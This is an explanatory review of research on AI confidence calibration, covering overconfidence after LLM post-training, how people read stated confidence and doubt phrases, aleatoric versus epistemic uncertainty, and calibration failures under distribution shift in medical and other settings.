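Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer or that pass a test. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after post-training, using the token probabilities of the options in multiple-choice questions. The table shows the larger model from each of three families.

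| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | ECE, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0% → 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3% → 24.5% |

Across all six models, post-training and the chat format together raised expected calibration error by an average of 15.8 percentage points, with most of the increase coming from post-training. Stated confidence also became less well calibrated.

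The chat format contributed to the models' overconfidence. They expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message, by 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings. Presenting the model's answer as the user's suggestion therefore improved calibration without retraining.

One likely cause is how developers score models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can only help. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested this kind of incentive on small models. Those rewarded only for right answers became the most overconfident, while those with a reward based on the Brier score were well calibrated.

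Post-training doesn't have to cause overconfidence, and further training can sometimes undo it. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers took a small Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning and trained it further on examples of correct answers. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was then 3.4%, compared with 13.5% for a version that got more reinforcement learning instead. It isn't clear whether this works as well for the largest models.

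### What readers believe

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied how well people can judge a model's answers from its text alone. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and normal explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers measured using token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for trivia.

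| Model | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence distinguished the two fairly well. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overestimate, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, so someone with a realistic idea of their usual accuracy could still have guessed too high.

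In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in confidence raised people's estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The answers also came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People gave longer answers higher estimates but were no better at telling which of them were right. They seem to have used length as a shortcut for judging the answers.

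Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases matched the model's internal confidence, using data from the second experiment rather than testing new people. They kept only the estimates people had made when the phrase happened to match. A match meant "not sure" when internal confidence was below one cut-off, "sure" when it was above a higher one, and "somewhat sure" in between. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers than those of people who had read the normal explanations.

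Some improvement was almost certain, because people respond to the phrases and the internal confidence is informative. The internal probabilities were uncorrected, although the researchers chose the cut-offs to suit their data, so this is close to a comparison of an uncorrected score with no score. The result still favours showing the score.

Matching the phrases did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. As in the income experiments, knowing that the AI might be wrong did little to help people who had no better answer.

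### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people would know from memory, and let them search the web. Three groups also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these responses from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. A fourth group had no AI. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

Kim and colleagues showed one group the responses without any expression of doubt. For the other two groups, half the responses began with a doubtful phrase, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). They chose those responses at random, so the phrases did not indicate whether a response was correct.

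| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same directions, but these could be due to chance. The "agreement" of the group without AI shows how often people would have reached the AI's answer on their own.

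An exploratory analysis split the final answers by whether the AI was right.

| Final answers right | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, response without the phrase | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, response with the phrase | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, response without the phrase | 94.8% | 32.8% |
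| Impersonal group, response with the phrase | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The AI's expressions of doubt reduced overreliance but did not remove it, since people without the AI still did best on the questions it got wrong. Doubt expressed in the first person may also have made people more careful in general. Even when a response expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group followed fewer wrong answers than people who never saw doubt expressed.

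Phrases of doubt added at random made people more accurate because the AI was right only half the time, so almost anything that made people rely on it less was an improvement. In the table, a first-person phrase reduced correct answers by three in every 100 when the AI was right and increased them by about eight when it was wrong. At those rates, adding the phrase at random raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time, or about 43% for the impersonal phrase. Below these error rates, random doubt would make people less accurate, and only phrases that appeared mainly on wrong answers would help.

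The phrases also seem to have prompted some checking. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the responses with a phrase and 23% of those without. But having an AI answer reduced searching far more than any phrase increased it. In the group with no AI, 93% of answers involved a search, compared with 19% in the group whose AI expressed no doubt.

### When the answer has no score

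Removing the percentage from a classifier's screen leaves only the label, but a chatbot's reply can still sound confident without a percentage. The clearest evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people believed an answer more when its explanation was longer, even though the extra text didn't help them judge the answer.

Ordinary phrasing can have a similar effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases. They did so 68% of the time after "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, and equally often after "I'm fairly sure it's". They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

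Withholding a language model's uncorrected confidence score leaves readers with another uncorrected signal, the impression of confidence its text gives. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" followed by four assured paragraphs gets both signals, and they may conflict. To correct a language model's confidence fully, a developer would have to match the wording and length of its answers, as well as its score, to its accuracy.

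The confidence that language models state can be difficult to correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of questions, whether their answers are right or wrong. Rescaling these scores would lower them but couldn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers might do so.

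### Real models and longer use

Few recent experiments with working language models have varied the confidence the model expresses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to language models. Those with access were more confident at every point measured. They were still overconfident, but less so for a given level of confidence. When they said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for those without access. Access to a model therefore doesn't always make people's confidence less accurate, although this experiment can't separate the effect of the models' tone from that of their knowledge.

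*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked a model's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A change in the trust people report is thus weak evidence that they use a model differently. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied whether an adviser was a person or a language model, and whether its advice was always helpful or mixed, but not how sure the adviser sounded.

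It is uncertain whether people would learn to interpret a real model's stated confidence over weeks of use. In the dot experiment, people adjusted to overconfident scores within 50 rounds, but those scores were too high in the same way throughout. The error in a language model's stated confidence changes with the difficulty of the question. Someone who learned from easy science questions that a model's "90%" is too low would trust it even more on a hard logic problem, where it is likely to be too high.

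## Unfamiliar cases and uncertainty that a single score leaves out

Two answers with the same score can call for different responses. Suppose a program predicts that an arthritis drug will help two patients, and gives both predictions a score of 60%. One patient has a common form of the disease and resembles 4,000 earlier patients, of whom the drug helped 2,400. The other also has a rare kidney condition and resembles only five earlier patients, of whom the drug helped three.

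The 60% is well supported for the patient with common arthritis, because the true rate among such patients is very likely between 58% and 62%. For the patient with the kidney condition, three successes out of five are compatible with any rate from about 15% to 95%. The doctor can't see this difference, because a softmax score depends only on the logits for the case at hand, not on how many similar cases the model learned from.

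The uncertainty about common arthritis is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the outcome itself. The uncertainty about the kidney patient is largely epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge or data and could be reduced with more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the growing interest in this distinction to the use of machine learning in applications where safety matters.

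### Deciding now or finding out more

Another thousand records of common arthritis would leave the rate near 60%, so the doctor may as well decide now by weighing the drug's likely benefit against its side effects.

Waiting could be worthwhile for the kidney patient. Suppose the drug helps either 95% or 25% of such patients, the two possibilities are equally likely, and a kidney specialist knows which is true. The average is 60%, so a doctor who predicts success without asking the specialist will be right 60% of the time. A doctor who asks will predict success if the rate is 95% and failure if it is 25%. That doctor will be right (95% + 75%) / 2 = 85% of the time.

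LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 American clinicians to imagine that an AI agent had sent them a prescription to review because its confidence was low. In one scenario, several drugs were defensible and the evidence favoured none of them. In the other, the agent's training data contained few patients like this one. About 60% of the clinicians said the two scenarios required fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have treated them the same way. Their preferred displays also differed.

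| Preferred display | Evidence favours no drug | Patient rare in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's data only, no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Most of these clinicians worked in a single hospital system, and they were stating preferences, not making decisions. The survey therefore doesn't show that the displays they preferred would help them.

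### Whether the two kinds can be separated

What counts as chance depends on what the system can observe. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (*Balancing the Unknown*, 2025) note that more examples with the same variables can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but adding a relevant variable might. If a blood test could show which arthritis patients will respond to the drug, much of the uncertainty behind the 60% would disappear.

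More data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves mathematically that some uncertainty that isn't due to chance remains no matter how much of the usual kind of data a system collects. A single observation from a different source can remove it. Similarly, a bank's own records never show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, but another lender's records might.

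Estimating the two kinds separately is harder still. A common method is an ensemble, which means training several models on the same task, often from different random starting points, and comparing their predictions. The models should agree where they have learned from many similar cases, and may differ where they have learned from few. For a yes-or-no prediction, a standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy

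H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. The ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

H(average p) = average of H(p) + disagreement

The average entropy of the individual models' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the models estimates epistemic uncertainty. Five invented predictions for each arthritis patient show how this works.

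| Patient | Five models' predictions | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common arthritis | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Rare kidney condition | 95%, 90%, 60%, 35%, 20% | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

In tests on real models, the two kinds of uncertainty have been harder to separate. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that ensembles separated them better than the other methods it compared, but that the two estimates still influenced each other. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither of two common methods could separate them, and warned against relying on such estimates in high-stakes decisions without thorough testing.

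The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites results in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty (from randomness in the data) detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty (from lack of data). It recommends starting from the practical task, such as deciding when a system should abstain, and using whichever estimate works for it. The distinction still helps a doctor think about whether a specialist's opinion is worth getting, but current methods often can't justify showing the doctor a message like "uncertainty from lack of data: high".

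### When the cases change

Correcting scores using past cases works only if new cases are similar. Suppose a developer corrects an AI's scores at one hospital, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time there. Of every 100 such answers, 80 concern clear scans, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and 20 concern blurred scans, where it is right 40% of the time. That makes 72 + 8 = 80 right answers.

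Another hospital has older scanners, so of every 100 answers marked 80%, 40 concern clear scans and 60 concern blurred ones. Among these answers, the AI is still right on 90% of clear scans and 40% of blurred ones, so it gets 36 + 24 = 60 right, though the screen still shows 80%. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of scans of either type and follows the AI whenever its score exceeds 70%. For every 100 such scans, the doctor gets ten more right than without the AI at the original hospital, but ten fewer at the new one.

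A developer who knows how the mix has changed can sometimes correct the score without collecting new outcomes. In this example, counting each old clear scan half as much and each old blurred scan three times as much gives the correct 60%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that such reweighting requires the chance of each outcome for a given input to be the same in both places, and the old data to cover every kind of case found in the new data. Reweighting can't help if the older scanners produce a kind of blur that the original hospital never had.

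In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around it). They fitted a temperature for each condition on 202 more images from the same system, then tested the networks on about 1,800 images from another system.

| Network and condition | ECE, uncorrected → corrected | Confidence in wrong answers |
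|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 2.2% → 2.8% | 83.3% → 86.4% |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 18.1% → 18.1% | 72.1% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 4.9% → 4.6% | 79.1% → 81.9% |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 10.0% → 10.5% | 70.2% → 74.1% |

Correction hardly changed the calibration error on the new images, but it raised the networks' confidence in their wrong answers in every case. Zhang and colleagues emphasise this increase as a danger, but it was inevitable because the networks were underconfident on the 202 images. The fitted temperatures were therefore all below 1, which raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong. The lack of improvement in calibration is more informative. The calibration set was also small, and the researchers had already used it to choose between versions of each network. Forbidding temperatures below 1, as Mattei and Loureiro suggest,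 would have left the scores unchanged.

The networks also became worse at distinguishing patients with each condition from those without it, with AUC falling by 7 to 13 points. Heat maps showed that DenseNet usually focused on the upper right lung when it was highly confident of a pneumothorax, including in all eight cases where there was none. It may have learned where the condition tended to appear in the original hospital system's images, which could partly explain the decline. An ensemble might not reveal such a mistake, since networks trained on the same images could all learn it and agree.

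Correction helped more in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), which tested image classifiers on subtypes missing from their training data, much as a classifier trained to recognize dogs from some breeds might later be shown others. On one dataset, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 2.5% to 1.4% on familiar subtypes, but the error on unfamiliar ones remained high, falling from 21.7% to 17.8%. On another dataset, the error on unfamiliar subtypes fell from 19.3% to 8.3%. A more flexible correction fitted the familiar subtypes best but transferred worst to unfamiliar ones.

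These results make sense if a correction helps on unfamiliar cases only when it moves scores in the right direction for those cases. Classifiers tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar cases, so a correction that lowers scores should help somewhat, while one that raises them may do harm. This might also explain why Hekler and colleagues found that correction improved newer networks' calibration on slightly degraded images but could worsen it on severely degraded ones. Those networks tend to be underconfident on ordinary images, so correction raises their scores.

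Data can also change over time. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025), correcting confidence scores improved calibration for 8 of 15 laboratory tests. The correction worked less well the more the new compounds differed from those in the calibration set.

### Averages and individual cases

At the original hospital, answers marked 80% were right 80% of the time overall, but they were right on 90% of the clear scans and 40% of the blurred ones. Calibration guarantees only the average, so a patient with a blurred scan has no reason to rely on the score. Multicalibration addresses this problem, but only for groups that the developer has specified and has enough data on.

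*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction sets for whether hospital patients would survive. With a single cut-off for all patients who died, the sets included death for only 0% of those the model had placed in the lowest-risk third in one database and 1.5% in another. Using a separate cut-off for each level of risk raised these figures to about 90%.

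Individual predictions can also depend on which model a developer happened to choose. According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), two independently trained models disagree about as often as either is wrong. Two loan-screening programs that are each 90% accurate would therefore disagree on about ten of every 100 applicants. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel (2026) argues that organisations using an AI system should receive information about such disagreement so they can judge whether its output is reliable enough for a particular person.

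### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs estimates how much a new case differs from the training data. One method measures the distance between the network's internal representation of the case and those of its training cases, and flags the case if that distance exceeds a cut-off. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports that existing detectors distinguished familiar from unfamiliar datasets of images, sound and motion with high accuracy. Recognising a different dataset is probably easier than spotting one unusual patient among ordinary ones.

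A person won't necessarily judge an unfamiliar case better than the AI. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a system that hands flagged cases to a person, and notes that the AI may still do better on cases that are only slightly unusual. The designer therefore has to consider both how unusual the cases are and how well people and the AI perform when choosing the cut-off.

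Detectors also miss changes that leave the inputs looking the same. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that a system that never receives the true outcomes can detect a change in its inputs, but not in how those inputs relate to outcomes. If bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, patients' scans and records may look the same as before. A program that predicts recovery would then be overconfident, and the detector would give no warning.

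### Showing people more than one number

People may not notice unfamiliar cases without help. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on an AI more for unfamiliar cases, even though it was less accurate on them. Several experiments have since tested whether more information about uncertainty changes what people do.

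Marusich and colleagues estimated uncertainty by measuring how much the model's predictions varied across 100 slightly altered copies of each profile. In their first experiment, showing this uncertainty as a single value slightly improved people's accuracy. A second experiment, with 600 people, compared a single value with a display of the whole spread of predictions. The spread could have shown people how reliable each value was, but it made no detectable difference to their accuracy (p = 0.60).

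Neither experiment separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The profiles came from the same datasets as the model's training data, so probably few were very unfamiliar to it. People also had the same information as the AI. A wide spread might be more useful to an expert who knows something about an unusual case that the model doesn't.

Holstein and colleagues tested the distinction directly by asking 80 people to estimate house prices. Participants gave a first estimate, saw the AI's price range and could then revise their answer. A tutorial had told half of them that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

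weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The AI's estimate here is the middle of its range. Someone who moves from $300,000 to $350,000 after seeing an AI estimate of $400,000 has moved halfway towards it, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave less weight to wider ranges, but the label made no significant difference. Ignoring the label did them no harm, because the simulated AI's errors grew as the range widened in the same way under both labels.

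In a second experiment, another 80 people saw a total range, and half of them also saw a level for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight was 0.45 with the two levels and 0.48 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who saw both levels, the weight fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, and more of either kind lowered it. This suggests that people can consider both kinds of uncertainty at once. But higher levels probably came with wider total ranges, so people may have responded only to the width.

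Knowing the source of uncertainty should mainly help people choose what to do next, but participants in these experiments could only revise an estimate. They couldn't look for similar houses or ask a local estate agent. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether knowing the source would help a doctor decide when to consult a specialist.

Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. In their experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Both kinds reduced reliance compared with a prediction shown alone, but uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced it more than uncertainty from limits in the model's knowledge. The opposite pattern might be better, because a person may know something that fills a gap in the model's knowledge but is unlikely to guess better than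 the AI when the outcome is partly random.

People don't necessarily use disagreement between models, even though it might be easier to understand than these labels. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a display that showed two assessments of a price, one from an image and one from a list of attributes. People followed the AI's advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed. Seeing them conflict made no difference, although it could have helped people identify the AI's errors. Such a display could therefore increase overreliance, especially when the assessments agree on a wrong answer. The interface didn't explain what disagreement meant, so a clearer one might work better.

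*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that giving people more detail, by showing a language model's uncertainty for each word or reasoning step, did not reliably make their answers more accurate.

### When people believe someone has checked the score

A corrected score can mislead more than an uncorrected one when the cases change. In the two-hospital example, suppose the AI's answers with a corrected score of 80% had an uncorrected score of 65%. The doctor, who follows only scores above 70%, would have ignored those answers without the correction and been right 70% of the time at both hospitals. With the corrected score, the doctor follows them and is right 80% of the time at the original hospital but only 60% at the other.

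Doctors' trust in the correction could make this worse. Suppose the uncorrected score was 90% instead, and doctors had learned to subtract 25 points from it. They would read it as 65% and keep their own answers. If they then heard that someone had corrected the scores, they might take the new 80% at face value and follow the AI, even at the hospital where it is right only 60% of the time.

None of the experiments described so far tests whether people behave this way. The clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues also rated the safety of two imaginary agents, one labelled "calibrated" and the other "uncalibrated", compared with an agent that never referred cases to a clinician. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant equally safe, the calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. The clinicians had no performance figures for either agent, so the word "calibrated" itself seems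 to have influenced their ratings, but a safety rating doesn't show how they would use a score.

The city-photo experiments by Li and colleagues suggest the opposite. People who read that their AI was well calibrated adopted its answers hardly more often than people who had not been told. But that statement was true throughout the task, and they weren't told that anyone had checked the scores on similar photos.

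A direct test would randomly assign people to see corrected or uncorrected scores, and tell half of each group that an independent body had checked the scores. After some practice, participants would see a different kind of case, for which both sets of scores were too high. The experiment could show whether people who believed the scores had been checked took longer to stop following wrong answers, and whether it helped to tell them where the check was done and on which cases.
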